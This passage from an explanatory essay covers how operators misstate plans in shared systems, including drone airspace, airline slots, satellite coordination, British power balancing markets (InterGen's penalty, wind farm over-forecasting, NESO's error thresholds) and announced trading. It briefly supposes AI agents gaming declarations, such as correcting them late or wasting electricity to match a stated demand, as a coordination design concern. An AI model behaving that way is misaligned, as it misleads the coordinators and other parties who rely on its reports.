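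Drone operators share an interest in safety, but they also compete for airspace. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that most proposals let operators reserve airspace for free and cancel later, and that designers have largely ignored strategic behaviour. A delivery company that doesn't yet know when a parcel will be ready could reserve the route at 14:00, 14:30, 15:00 and 15:30, then cancel three of them. Each declaration would honestly describe a flight the company might make, but competitors would see the route as taken at all four times.

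In simulations of heavy traffic, *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025) also found that first come, first served favours operators who can submit their plans faster. If another plan arrives while a provider is still checking for conflicts, the provider's information about the airspace is out of date and it has to restart the check. An operator with a poor connection, or one under a cyberattack that floods its network, can therefore lose out repeatedly.

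The European Union has nevertheless adopted this principle. Its regulation on U-space, the EU's name for airspace with automated drone services, has applied since January 2023. In designated areas, an operator must obtain an authorisation before each flight, and service providers process requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. Each authorisation sets thresholds for deviation. Where a member state also requires conformance monitoring, the provider must alert the drone's operator, other drone operators nearby, other providers and air traffic control when a drone exceeds these thresholds.

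In the United States, most commercial drones still can't fly beyond the operator's sight without an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already evaluates services that support such flights. Its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires test reports from providers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring. Part 108, a rule proposed in August 2025, would replace the waivers with general rules under which approved data services help keep drones apart.

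The final Part 108 rule was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The FAA sent it to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July without making the text public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

Much of the controversy concerns crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Under the proposal, they would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not around airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. This would give pilots a reason to broadcast, but those who didn't would have to avoid small drones that may be very hard to see. The FAA reopened the consultation on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan notes that the US government's audit office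 later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

### When reporting a delay cost airlines their place

US airlines once had a good reason to conceal delays from the FAA. When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the FAA runs a ground delay programme, which gives each flight a later landing slot and delays its departure to match. Until the late 1990s, the FAA allocated these slots by the latest estimated arrival times, so an airline that reported a delay moved its flight down the queue.

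Suppose airlines A, B and C each have a flight due to land, at 12:00, 12:05 and 12:10. Fog leaves only three landing slots, at 12:10, 12:30 and 12:50. Airline A discovers a mechanical fault and knows its flight can't land before 12:30.

| Flight | Scheduled | Old method, if A reports the fault | New method, first step | New method, final slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 12:50 | 12:10 | 12:30 |
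| B | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:30 | 12:10 |
| C | 12:10 | 12:30 | 12:50 | 12:50 |

Under the old method, reporting the fault put A's flight behind both of the others. It would be ready at 12:30 but couldn't land until 12:50, so reporting the fault added a second delay to the first. If A said nothing, it kept the 12:10 slot, missed it, and could hope that controllers would fit the flight in when it arrived. Meanwhile, no other airline could plan to use that slot. Cancellations caused a similar problem, because an airline that announced one lost its slot.

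In the reform's first step, rationing by schedule, the FAA allocates slots in the order of the original timetable. Reporting a fault no longer affects this order, so A receives the 12:10 slot either way. The second step, called Compression, fills the slots that airlines can't use. B moves up to 12:10, and in return A receives B's 12:30 slot. A now lands as soon as it can, B gains 20 minutes and C loses nothing compared with the first step.

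C would have done better under the old method if A's airline had been honest, but it had no reason to be. Vossen and Ball (2006), in *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs*, interpret Compression as barter mediated by the FAA. Compression also rewards an airline for cancelling early. If A and C belonged to the same airline and it cancelled A, Compression would offer the free slot to C first, and C would land at 12:10 instead of 12:50.

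The FAA thus got better declarations without catching or fining anyone. Under the earlier condition for deterring false declarations, it reduced the gain from concealment instead of raising the expected penalty. This is probably the most useful precedent in aviation for a coordinator of AI agents, because an agent that loses its place in the queue whenever it corrects a declaration will learn to correct them late or not at all.

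Schummer and Vohra (2013), in *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, proved that an airline can't gain under Compression by misreporting how early its flights could arrive. But they also found that Compression doesn't fully respect the airlines' claims to their original slots, since a group of airlines could sometimes do better by trading those slots among themselves. They proposed a mechanism without this flaw, based on cycles of trades in which each participant gives up one slot for another it prefers.

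Schummer and Abizada (2017), in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, also looked at cancellations and delay costs. A delay may cost an airline far more if the aircraft is full of passengers with connecting flights, so an efficient allocation would take such costs into account. The FAA doesn't ask about them. Schummer and Abizada partly justify this by showing that no mechanism can be fully efficient if it gives airlines good incentives to report arrival times and cancel flights. Any mechanism with those incentives will sometimes allocate slots so that a swap could help one airline without hurting another. They designed mechanisms that give airlines better incentives than the current one and still meet the FAA's design constraints.

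### Slots that airlines keep by flying empty

Airport slots are a longer-term version of the same problem. At the busiest European airports, an airline needs permission to land or take off at a particular time, and it receives slots in series, such as every Tuesday at 08:00 for a whole season. An airline that used a series keeps it for the same season the next year. Slots at a full airport are scarce, so airlines have a motive to hold on to ones they don't need, if only to keep competitors out.

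Under the use-it-or-lose-it rule in the EU's slot regulation, an airline must operate at least 80% of a series of slots or lose its claim to the series. Slots returned before a deadline, 31 January for the summer season and 31 August for the winter, don't count against the airline. The rule also allows exceptions for events such as an airport closure. Like Gate Closure on the British grid, the deadline gives airlines time to correct a declaration without penalty while others can still use the capacity.

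The rule makes hoarding more expensive but doesn't remove the motive. To keep a series of 30 slots, an airline has to operate 24 flights. Suppose only 18 would make a profit and each of the others would lose £20,000. Flying six more would cost £120,000, and the airline will do it if next year's slots are worth more than that. In December 2021, when the pandemic had reduced demand, Lufthansa's chief executive said the airline would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to protect its slots, even though the EU had temporarily lowered the threshold to 50%.

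This is a real example of the earlier problem in which the fleet agent wasted electricity to make its demand match its declaration. An airline that flies an empty aircraft still keeps to its plan. A rule for AI agents that reserve shared capacity would therefore need another way to discourage excessive reservations, such as a fee for holding them or a charge for cancelling late. Either could also discourage the delivery company from booking four drone routes for one parcel.

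### Satellites without a controller

The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns satellite operators of possible collisions. Operators can upload their satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, to its Space-Track website, so that the warnings reflect where the satellites are going to go and not just where they have been. Most of this sharing is voluntary. Nobody can order a satellite to change course as a controller can instruct a pilot, so two operators that receive a warning have to work out between themselves who should move.

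If two spacecraft at risk of colliding both move, they may dodge into each other. To prevent this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that SpaceX's Starlink satellites would move out of the way and NASA would not manoeuvre its own spacecraft in those encounters. The agreement works because both want to avoid a collision and neither gains by misleading the other.

Starlink satellites decide on their collision-avoidance manoeuvres autonomously, using warnings sent from the ground. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that they performed 144,404 manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, or about 790 a day, which human operators could hardly negotiate one by one. But when a satellite changes course, its published path becomes out of date, so other operators depend on SpaceX to publish the new one promptly.

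An operator that shares no information can undermine this arrangement. In December 2025, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls reported that a satellite from a recent Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and blamed a lack of coordination. CAS Space, which launched the satellite, replied that it had checked for possible collisions before the launch and that the encounter occurred nearly two days after the satellite separated from its rocket. Perhaps neither the launch company nor the satellite's operator took responsibility for declaring the satellite's path.

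SpaceX has since tried to rely less on declarations. In January 2026 it announced Stargaze, a system that tracks other objects using the star-sensing cameras on its satellites, and said it would share the resulting collision warnings with other operators for free. It described an encounter in late 2025 with a satellite whose operator didn't publish its plans. The two satellites were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart until the other one manoeuvred five hours beforehand, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. By SpaceX's account, Stargaze detected the change and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. Observation alone would probably not have left enough time to respond if the other satellite had manoeuvred only minutes before the encounter.

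## What happens when power stations misstate their plans?

A British power station can earn money directly from a misleading schedule, because the grid operator uses the schedule to calculate how much to pay the station, whereas airlines gain only indirectly from a misleading flight plan, by avoiding a delay.

### Payments measured from a declaration

Power stations send NESO half-hourly estimates of their output, called Physical Notifications. Like the fleet agent's figures, these become final at Gate Closure, an hour ahead. Stations also set prices for departing from them, called offers for producing more and bids for producing less. NESO accepts whichever it needs to keep supply equal to demand. This market is called the Balancing Mechanism. According to Ofgem (2025), it accounts for a large part of the £2.7 billion that NESO spent on balancing in 2024–25, or about £30 for the average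 household.

NESO pays a station for the difference between the output it declared and the output NESO asks for. A station can therefore gain by overstating or understating its planned output, as two invented examples show.

| | Real plan | Notification | NESO's instruction | NESO pays for | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 200 MW | 0 MW | Run at 200 MW | 200 MW more | None |
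| Wind farm | 80 MW | 100 MW | Stop | 100 MW less | 80 MW less |

The gas plant was going to run anyway, so NESO gets nothing for its money. The wind farm does stop, but NESO also pays it for 20 megawatts it couldn't have produced. False notifications can also make these instructions more likely, since the gas plant's makes supply look short and the wind farm's makes the power lines look overloaded.

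Similar gaming happens in markets outside Britain, and *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025) traces it to firms inflating the baselines they report themselves. Researchers have proposed monitoring those baselines, calculating them from past data, capping prices and choosing bids partly at random. Price caps make gaming less profitable but leave some incentive for it.

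### InterGen's four days in 2016

In the winter of 2016 Britain had little spare generating capacity, and the grid operator, then part of National Grid, worried most about the "darkness peak" between about 17:00 and 19:00. On 31 October and on 7, 8 and 15 November, the generating company InterGen misled the operator about whether its stations would run through that peak. Ofgem's *Final notice regarding the imposition of a financial penalty* (2020) describes the usual sequence of events on those days.

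| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:00–11:30 | InterGen's traders notified the operator that one or more stations would produce nothing from 12:00 for the rest of the day. They called this "pulling the PN". |
| From 12:00 | The operator paid at least one station to keep running at its minimum level until the peak, or just before it. |
| 13:30–15:30 | The traders, who had generally secured the payment by now, sent new notifications showing that the stations would run through the peak and for the rest of the day. |
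| 17:00–19:00 | The peak arrived, for which InterGen had intended to generate all along. |

The operator paid for the whole afternoon because it couldn't safely wait and pay only for the peak. Thermal stations must stay off for several hours after shutting down, so a station that stopped at noon might not have been available again by five.

Several times, InterGen also overstated the minimum level at which a station could run steadily. There was no technical reason for the higher figure. A presentation by the energy regulators' association ERRA (2022) about a case involving another generator, EDF, explains why this minimum matters. The operator often needs a station's ability to increase output quickly more than it needs the energy, so it buys the smallest amount that will keep the station on. If a station raises its stated minimum from 200 to 250 megawatts and charges £1,000 per megawatt-hour,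 five hours of running cost the operator an extra £250,000.

Meter readings could not have exposed the false notifications. InterGen corrected its figures for the peak more than an hour beforehand, so the final figures matched its real plan. The stations ran during the afternoon because the operator had paid InterGen to run them.

Ofgem relied instead on InterGen's contracts. The company had already sold electricity for those days, which it could either generate or buy from others. It bought some, but not enough to cover its contracts, and none for the peak. Ofgem found that InterGen's staff knew, or ought to have known, that high prices would prevent the company from buying the rest. InterGen therefore needed to generate, regardless of what it told the operator.

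A mismatch between contracts and notifications doesn't prove deception by itself. NESO accepts that a company's commercial position may differ from its generation schedule, for example because the company plans to buy the difference. InterGen had no realistic way to do that. Ofgem also didn't have to establish exactly what each trader believed, because REMIT, the European regulation on wholesale energy markets, covers false signals that the sender "ought to have known" were false.

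Routinely matching notifications against trades might catch such cases sooner. But Energy UK, an industry trade association, warned in its *Response to NESO Call for Input on Balancing Settlement and Dispatch* (2026) that too much transparency, through matching notifications and making companies bid separately for each unit, could encourage strategic behaviour and leave fewer willing buyers and sellers.

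Another market participant noticed suspicious activity by InterGen in October and November 2016 and reported it. Ofgem opened its investigation in May 2017 and issued the final notice almost three years later. It also found weaknesses in InterGen's internal controls.

Ofgem put InterGen's gain at £12.8 million, and the company agreed to pay £12.791 million in restitution. Ofgem also set a penalty of £35 million, which it cut by 30% to £24.5 million because InterGen admitted the breach and settled early. InterGen thus had to pay £37.291 million in total. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, a scheme with these totals pays on average if the chance of detection and punishment is less than

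12.791 / 37.291 ≈ 34%.

Without the discount, the break-even chance of punishment would have been 27%. A discount for admissions can still strengthen deterrence if it helps the regulator punish more cases, but in this example it would have to raise the chance of punishment by more than a quarter. Nobody knows the real chance, because undetected schemes leave no record. A regulator that learned of the case from another company probably shouldn't assume the chance was above one in three.

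### High prices without a false declaration

Other generators later profited from the same weakness without necessarily lying. In the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23, some thermal stations changed their notifications for the evening peak to zero shortly before Gate Closure, then charged the operator very high prices to keep running. According to City A.M.'s *Ofgem cracks down on generators that left customers with a £3bn bill*, the tactic was within the rules and led to prices of up to £6,000 per megawatt-hour. BNN Bloomberg's *UK energy secretary urges watchdog to probe power trading tactic* put the revenue from it at £525 million.

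Unlike InterGen's notifications, these could be true. A station that has sold no power for the evening may really intend to switch off unless the operator pays it enough. Its notification is then accurate but also serves as a threat, and a rule that only requires accuracy can't prevent that.

In October 2023, Ofgem introduced a licence condition to limit what power stations can charge after withdrawing at short notice. It applies to stations that have to stay off for more than an hour after shutting down. If such a station changes its notification from a positive figure to zero during the operational day, which starts at 05:00, it must not seek an "excessive benefit" from its offers. Ofgem found that the condition moderated these prices.

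But a station could still declare before the day began that it would generate nothing. Two gas-fired stations told NESO in advance that on 8 January 2025, a cold day with little wind, they would generate in the morning and switch off at about 13:00. NESO paid them between £2,900 and £5,750 per megawatt-hour to keep running into the evening. It paid a third station £600 per megawatt-hour to interrupt a planned outage. The three received just over £19 million of the £20 million that NESO spent on balancing that day, and none breached the condition.

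Ofgem considered also covering notifications made the day before, but decided against it because stations coming back from an outage might return more slowly for fear of breaching the rule. The third station shows why this matters, since NESO needed its owner to change a truthful notification of zero. Earlier declarations also give NESO more time to find alternatives, although it had few on 8 January. Ofgem's review found no clear trend of stations moving their withdrawals to the day before, but it found further cases of very high prices.

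### Wind farms that declared too much

Wind farms have the opposite incentive, to declare too much. Many are in Scotland, and the power lines to England can't always carry everything they produce. NESO therefore pays some of them to stop generating, which is called curtailment. A curtailed wind farm keeps the income from its contracts but loses any subsidy it would have earned by generating.

Intini and Waterson (2023), in *Strategic behaviour by wind generators*, studied wind farms whose subsidy was worth just under £50 per megawatt-hour. On average, they received almost £70 for each megawatt-hour curtailed. A wind farm therefore gained about £20 by curtailing a megawatt-hour it would otherwise have produced. If it had declared a megawatt-hour it would not have produced, it lost no subsidy and gained the full £70.

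The study covered 107 Scottish wind farms over 509 days in 2018 and 2019. On an average day, the farms declared 51,147 megawatt-hours. Their output fell short of that by 7,518, or about 15%, even after Intini and Waterson added back the output lost to curtailment. Honest forecasts made an hour ahead should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, so an average shortfall this large is strong evidence of bias.

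The evidence that the bias was deliberate is weaker. Intini and Waterson found that the gap grew by 2,142 or 3,378 megawatt-hours a day, depending on the method, as the predicted chance of curtailment rose from zero to certainty. But curtailment is most likely on windy days, when the same percentage error produces a larger gap, and this part of their analysis didn't control separately for wind. By their figures, the gap was 11% of declared output on days with curtailment and 26% on other days. The 11% figure may be too low, because it's hard to establish what a stopped turbine would have produced. Still, wind farms that exaggerated only to get curtailment payments should have been more accurate on days without curtailment.

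A Bloomberg investigation made similar allegations about individual wind farms. It compared their forecasts with their output from 2018 to June 2023, at times when they weren't curtailed. Energy Voice reported in February 2024 that 40 of the 121 wind farms overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%. If the 40 exaggerated by as much while curtailed, consumers overpaid by about £51 million. Ofgem opened an investigation on the day a minister condemned the practice.

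Ofgem's settlements with two wind farms over curtailment were for excessive prices, not false forecasts. Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* reports that Beatrice Offshore Windfarm agreed to pay £33.14 million for charging too much to reduce its output. Bloomberg had separately found that Beatrice's forecasts were 6% to 10% too high between September 2021 and July 2022, but the payment wasn't a penalty for that. Another company, DWL, paid £5.53 million after Ofgem found that the assumptions behind its prices had probably led it to recover more than its costs. A wind farm can overcharge even when its forecasts are honest, so neither payment shows that Ofgem proved a false declaration.

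Capping the price wouldn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Intini and Waterson calculate that paying £50 per curtailed megawatt-hour would have saved £51.1 million over their sample period, or 28% of the payments. At that price, a wind farm would gain almost nothing by giving up real output, but it would still gain £50 for each megawatt-hour it falsely claimed it had planned to generate.

### Separating bias from noise

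NESO now checks notifications with two monthly measures. One is designed to find persistent overstatement or understatement, and the other to find large errors in either direction.

Net error = sum of (declared output − actual output) / sum of available capacity

Absolute error = sum of |declared output − actual output| / sum of available capacity

Declared output is the final notification, with a few technical adjustments. The sums cover every half hour of the month except when NESO accepted a bid or offer from the unit. For intermittent units (wind, solar and tidal), the net error should be between −3% and 3% and the absolute error below 9.4%.

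The table applies these thresholds to a wind farm with 100 megawatts available throughout the month and no accepted bids or offers.

| What the wind farm does | Net error | Absolute error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declares 4 MW too much | 4% | 4% | Fails net, passes absolute |
| Declares 12 MW too much, then 12 MW too little, in alternate half hours | 0% | 12% | Passes net, fails absolute |
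| Always declares 2.9 MW too much | 2.9% | 2.9% | Passes both |
| Declares 20 MW too much in one half hour out of ten and is otherwise accurate | 2% | 2% | Passes both |

A single measure would miss one of the problems that the first two wind farms cause. The first would be overpaid whenever NESO curtailed it. The second has no consistent bias to exploit, but NESO can't rely on its figures from one half hour to the next.

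The net measure works because honest errors tend to cancel out over time. Suppose a wind farm is always wrong by 9% of capacity, but the direction is random in each half hour. Over the 1,440 half hours of a 30-day month, its net error would typically be about 9%/√1,440, or 0.24%, far below a tolerance of 3%. But a bad weather forecast can be wrong in the same direction all day. If the direction changes only from one day to the next, the month contains just 30 independent errors, and the typical net error rises to 9%/√30, or 1.6%. An honest wind farm would then occasionally exceed 3%. NESO therefore doesn't intend to scrutinise isolated bad months strictly, and it allows at least six months of monitoring before it considers a formal notice to Ofgem.

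NESO took each wind unit's worst month in 2023 and set the thresholds at the level achieved by the best tenth of onshore units, rather than deriving them from a model of honest errors like this one. The thresholds therefore show what skilled forecasters can achieve, but they don't mark the boundary between honest error and deception.

The two measures can favour different forecasts, as can the charges for errors discussed earlier. Forecasting the median works best for absolute error, and forecasting the mean works best for net error. NESO recognises that deliberate bias can sometimes reduce absolute errors, but tells operators not to use it except for rounding.

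A company that knows the tolerance can exploit it, as the third wind farm does. NESO tries to limit this by requiring that forecasting models not consistently predict too high or too low, and by treating a persistent decline in accuracy as a possible failure even when errors stay within the thresholds. But a wind farm that had always overstated by 2.9% would show no decline.

The fourth wind farm is harder to catch, especially if it exaggerates only when it expects curtailment. Whenever it guesses correctly, NESO accepts its bid and both measures exclude that half hour. If this happens in half of the exaggerated half hours, its net error falls from 2% to about 1%. NESO had a good reason to exclude these periods, since units following its instructions had looked more accurate than they were. A regulator could look for selective exaggeration by comparing a wind farm's errors when curtailment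 was likely with its errors in similar weather when it wasn't.

InterGen could probably also have passed both tests, because they cover only final notifications and the company corrected its figures for the peak before they became final. NESO expects earlier notifications to be best estimates, but it sets no percentage threshold for them because weather and commercial plans legitimately change. Detecting a false early notification therefore still requires evidence of what the sender knew at the time.

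### What changed after monitoring began

Wind farms' notifications have become much more accurate. NESO first published its guidance in August 2024 and began formal monitoring in March 2025.

| Year | Mean net error | Mean absolute error | Wind units within the net threshold in a typical month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.95% | 14.03% | 107 |
| 2024 | 5.03% | 11.28% | 128 |
| 2025 | 3.36% | 9.10% | 162 |

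NESO attributes the improvement to better forecasting methods, changes in how often wind farms update their notifications, and its discussions with operators. Monitoring probably helped, but more than half of the improvement in both errors came between 2023 and 2024, before formal monitoring began. Bloomberg's allegations and Ofgem's investigation also fell in that period. The improvement does not show whether the earlier errors were deliberate, because careless and dishonest operators would both have reason to improve once NESO was watching.

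In June 2026, NESO proposed extending the thresholds to all types of unit. Its draft of the *Guidance Note* (2026) set a net threshold of ±1.0% and an absolute threshold of 2.4% for non-intermittent units, such as gas plants and batteries, with monitoring from 1 October. NESO adopted the extension on 18 September, but raised the absolute threshold to 2.6%, delayed monitoring to 1 January 2027, and excluded offshore hybrid assets and interconnectors, the cables that link Britain's grid to other countries. Solar and tidal units get the same thresholds as wind.

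NESO's figures for 2025 show that 292 non-intermittent units would have missed the new absolute threshold in a typical month. Many of the errors NESO describes had mundane causes. Some battery meters recorded the direction of power flow incorrectly, some small units produced power without sending a notification, and some gas plants drew a little electricity to keep their machinery warm. These are reasons to investigate a large deviation before treating it as deception.

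None of this monitoring puts a direct price on errors. Britain's settlement rules already include a charge for the difference between notified and actual output, but it is set at zero. Intini and Waterson recommended raising it. NESO (2026) asked the industry whether a charge would be better than guidance, and kept the guidance.

A single charge would be difficult to set. Suppose a wind farm knows exactly what it can produce, and would receive £70 for each invented megawatt-hour if NESO curtailed it. With a 10% chance of curtailment, exaggerating by one megawatt-hour earns £7 on average, and the wind farm pays the charge in the other 90% of cases. A charge of about £8 would remove the gain. With a 40% chance, the charge would have to be about £47. A chance that high is realistic, since the operator curtailed one wind farm in Intini and Waterson's sample on 42% of days. A charge high enough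 for that wind farm would penalise honest forecasting errors elsewhere more than necessary.

The delivery company's vans would count as a non-intermittent unit. With all 56 megawatts of charging capacity available, the agent's final notifications would be allowed an average error of less than 1.5 megawatts. Most existing units that draw power rather than produce it would miss that standard, as their median absolute error in 2025 was 9.89%.

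## What does announcing a trade in advance do to the trader?

An honest announcement of a large sale can cost the trader money, because anyone who hears it can sell first. It can also save the trader money by giving buyers time to prepare. Economists have modelled both effects, and which is larger depends mainly on who hears the announcement and how soon the trade follows.

### Sunshine and predators

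*Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) studies traders who announce the size of an order before placing it. These traders have no private information about what the asset is worth, such as a pension fund that sells shares because it needs cash. Announcing can help such a fund in two ways.

Announcing a trade in advance may convince buyers that the seller isn't hiding bad news. Suppose four funds each want to sell shares in a different company, and all the shares trade at £10. Two of the funds just need cash, and their shares are worth £10. The other two know of trouble that will cut the value of theirs to £9. Buyers who can't tell the funds apart will pay £9.50, the average value. If one of the funds that need cash announces its sale and buyers believe its reason, it gets £10. But the other three funds' shares are now worth £9.33 on average, so the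 fund that needed cash and stayed silent gets 17p a share less than it would have before the announcement.

An announcement can also bring more buyers to the market. Suppose a fund is selling 100,000 shares and each dealer wants a discount of 1p for every 2,000 shares it takes on. If five dealers share the sale equally, each takes 20,000 shares and the discount is 10p. If advance notice attracts ten dealers, each takes 10,000 and the discount falls to 5p. Admati and Pfleiderer found that announcing typically lowers the announcer's costs, but other traders may gain or lose.

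Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about a trader who is forced to sell. In their example, two large traders hold 8 shares each, the price is 116, and each share sold lowers the price by 1. One trader runs into financial trouble and has to sell everything. The other knows this and sells its own 8 shares at the same time. Their combined sales push the price down to 100, and the second trader then buys 10 shares as the price recovers to 110.

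The distressed trader sells at an average price of 108 and receives 864. If the predator had held its shares, the average would have been 112 and the proceeds 896. The predator sells 8 shares for 864 and buys 8 back for 832, so it gains the 32 that the distressed trader loses.

Predators do less damage when there are many of them, because each wants to buy back before the others do. In another of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's examples, two predators prey on one distressed trader, and the price falls about 3.3 below the level where it later settles. With 18 predators and nine distressed traders, who together hold the same number of shares as before, it falls only about 0.3 below that level. If the other traders have enough spare money, they start buying immediately instead of preying.

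### When trading ahead helps the seller

Brunnermeier and Pedersen assume that a sale lowers the price for as long as the model runs. In many real markets, the price quickly recovers part of the fall as new buyers arrive. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, show that when this happens, trading ahead of a sale can help the seller.

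Their model has three periods: before, during and after a sale that everyone can predict. Suppose the seller has 20 units, the price is $100, and each unit sold lowers the price by 5 cents. Half of that effect carries over to the next period. If nobody else responds, the seller gets $99 per unit. If many traders compete to profit from the sale, they sell 10 units beforehand, buy 15 while the seller is selling, and sell the remaining 5 afterwards. The price is then $99.50 in all three periods. Although these traders sell ahead of the seller, the seller gets 50 cents more per unit because the traders spread the pressure on the price over all three periods.

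A single trader who knows about the sale is more dangerous. Bessembinder and colleagues calculate that this trader still helps the seller if less than about 76% of a trade's effect on the price remains at the next trade, but hurts the seller if more does, assuming the sale reveals nothing about the asset's value. The outcome therefore depends on the time between the two trades. If 98% of the effect remains after each second, nearly all of it is left when the seller trades a second or two later, but only about 30% is left after a minute.

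They tested the theory on the United States Oil Fund, which tracks the oil price by holding futures (contracts to buy oil at a later date). Each month, the fund has to sell the contracts about to expire and buy ones that expire later. It publishes the dates on its website, and outsiders can estimate the amounts from the size of the fund. In one day in February 2009, it sold about 85,000 contracts, or 16% of the market's volume in that contract. One trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that profiting from the fund was very easy.

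The trading records for twelve of these monthly switches, from March 2008 to February 2009, don't support that view. On days when the fund traded, the gap between buying and selling prices for the expiring contract narrowed slightly, from 1.17 to 1.13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The number of accounts supplying buy orders rose from 9,698 to 10,470. Only about 1.4% of the temporary price effect in that contract remained after a minute. Using data on individual accounts, Bessembinder and colleagues found little or no sign of predatory strategies.

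The fund still paid about 0.25% each time it switched contracts, or 3% a year. The study can't show whether secrecy would have been cheaper, because the fund announced every switch. The market knew which day the fund would switch, but often not the exact time of the trades, because the fund used contracts that guaranteed it the day's closing price and left the trading to other firms.

### Comparing announced and hidden orders

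The cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid offers a better comparison. It runs on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. Traders can have the exchange split a large order into pieces and execute one every 30 seconds, in which case everyone can see the order's direction, total size and duration from the start. Or they can split the order themselves and reveal only each piece as it trades. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compares 465,000 announced orders with 4.3 million hidden ones from July 2025 to March 2026.

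Announced orders moved the price about 10 basis points less than comparable hidden orders while they executed, and their lasting effect on the price was about 5 basis points smaller. Other traders' share of trading in the same direction as the announced order fell by about 1.4 percentage points, and 9–11% fewer hidden orders started in that direction. Barone and Lillo found little to no evidence of front-running, or trading ahead of an order one knows is coming.

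Traders who announce their orders may differ from those who hide them. About 93% of the hidden orders came from traders who never announced one. But among traders who used both methods, the same trader's orders had about 7 basis points less lasting effect on the price when announced. A trader might still choose to announce only the orders that weren't based on private information. The size of the saving also depends on a few very active accounts. Without the busiest 1% of accounts, the average order moved the price only 2.2 basis points less when announced.

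These traders could also cancel their announced orders. They cancelled 34% of them, typically after about a fifth of the planned amount had traded. The exchange stopped another 15%, mostly because the trader had deposited too little money. Announcing a large order to mislead others and then cancelling it would resemble spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel. But the price moved back by only 0.45 basis points on average in the minute after a cancellation, so most cancelled announcements can't have misled the market much. Cancellations are also public, and a handful of accounts made most of them.

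Barone and Lillo acknowledge that none of this shows what would happen if announcements were compulsory. An announcement is reassuring partly because traders with secret information tend to avoid making one. Barone and Lillo point out that waiting is costly for traders whose information will soon be public. A duty to announce would include these traders too, so buyers would learn less from the fact that a trader had announced.

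### Making company insiders announce

Company insiders are the hardest case for sunshine trading, because buyers have good reason to suspect that insiders know something they don't. Fried (1998), in *Reducing the Profitability of Corporate Insider Trading Through Pretrading Disclosure*, saw this suspicion as useful. Fried calculated that American insiders were making almost $5 billion a year from insider trading despite tougher penalties, and argued that they should have to disclose their trades beforehand.

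Suppose an executive knows that bad news will cut the share price from $50 to $40. If she secretly sells 100,000 shares at $50, she avoids a loss of $1 million. If she has to announce the sale first, buyers will wonder why she is selling, and the price may fall before she can trade. If it falls to $44, she avoids a loss of only $400,000. The requirement reduces the gain from misbehaving instead of increasing the penalty, so no regulator has to prove what she knew.

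The cost falls partly on honest insiders. If an executive announces that she will sell 100,000 shares to buy a house, investors might suspect bad news and push the price from $50 to $48, which would lose her $200,000. She could reduce the suspicion by selling the same number of shares every quarter, but not if she needs the money at once. The rule also has to prevent false announcements. An executive could announce a large purchase to raise the price and then never make it, or announce a sale to lower the price before buying.

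Fried later argued in *Advance Disclosure of Managers’ Stock Trades* (2006) that executives still made billions each year by timing their sales, and that advance disclosure would go far toward solving the problem. South Korea now has a similar rule for large insider trades.

### How a trading plan became an option

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a different approach in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, which covers pre-arranged share sales. If an executive learns bad news after giving her broker a plan, the sale can go ahead and she keeps her defence against an insider trading charge, because she made the decision before she knew. But buyers don't see the plan, so the price doesn't react to it.

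The freedom to cancel gave these plans an unintended value. Suppose an executive adopts a plan to sell shares at the market price, now $50, without knowing what will happen next. Just before the sale, she learns news that will move the price to either $40 or $60, with equal probability. The table shows what each share is worth to her once the news is public.

| News | No plan, so she can't sell | Plan she can't cancel | Plan she can cancel |
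|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | $40 | $50 | $50, by letting the sale go ahead |
| Good | $60 | $50 | $60, by cancelling |
| Average | $50 | $50 | $55 |

The right to cancel is worth $500,000 on average for 100,000 shares. The executive never makes a false statement, and she had no inside information when she adopted her plan. She can usually cancel without committing insider trading, because the law prohibits buying or selling on inside information and she does neither. The SEC's staff accepted this, but warned that cancelling could cast doubt on whether the insider had adopted the plan in good faith.

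A wide tolerance gives the trader a smaller version of the same option. If the executive had to go ahead with the sale but could sell 30% more or less than she planned, she would sell 130,000 shares on bad news and 70,000 on good news. She would gain $300,000 either way, unless another rule stopped her from using the information.

Research on actual plans found signs of abuse. In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, Jagolinzer (2009) showed that insiders with these plans tended to sell after good performance and before bad, and that they earned more from their timing than colleagues who sold without plans. They also tended to cancel planned sales before good news, as the example predicts. In *Gaming the System*, Larcker and colleagues (2021) studied more than 20,000 plans and identified three warning signs: a short wait before the first sale, a plan for only one sale, and a sale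 before the next earnings announcement. These signs suggest a cruder form of abuse, in which some insiders already knew the news when they adopted their plans.

The SEC amended the rule in December 2022, and the main changes took effect in February 2023. Directors and officers must now certify that they have no inside information when they adopt a plan, then wait at least 90 days before their first sale. The SEC also restricted overlapping plans and limited most insiders to one single-sale plan a year. Companies must report each quarter which directors and officers adopted or ended plans, but don't have to reveal the planned prices.

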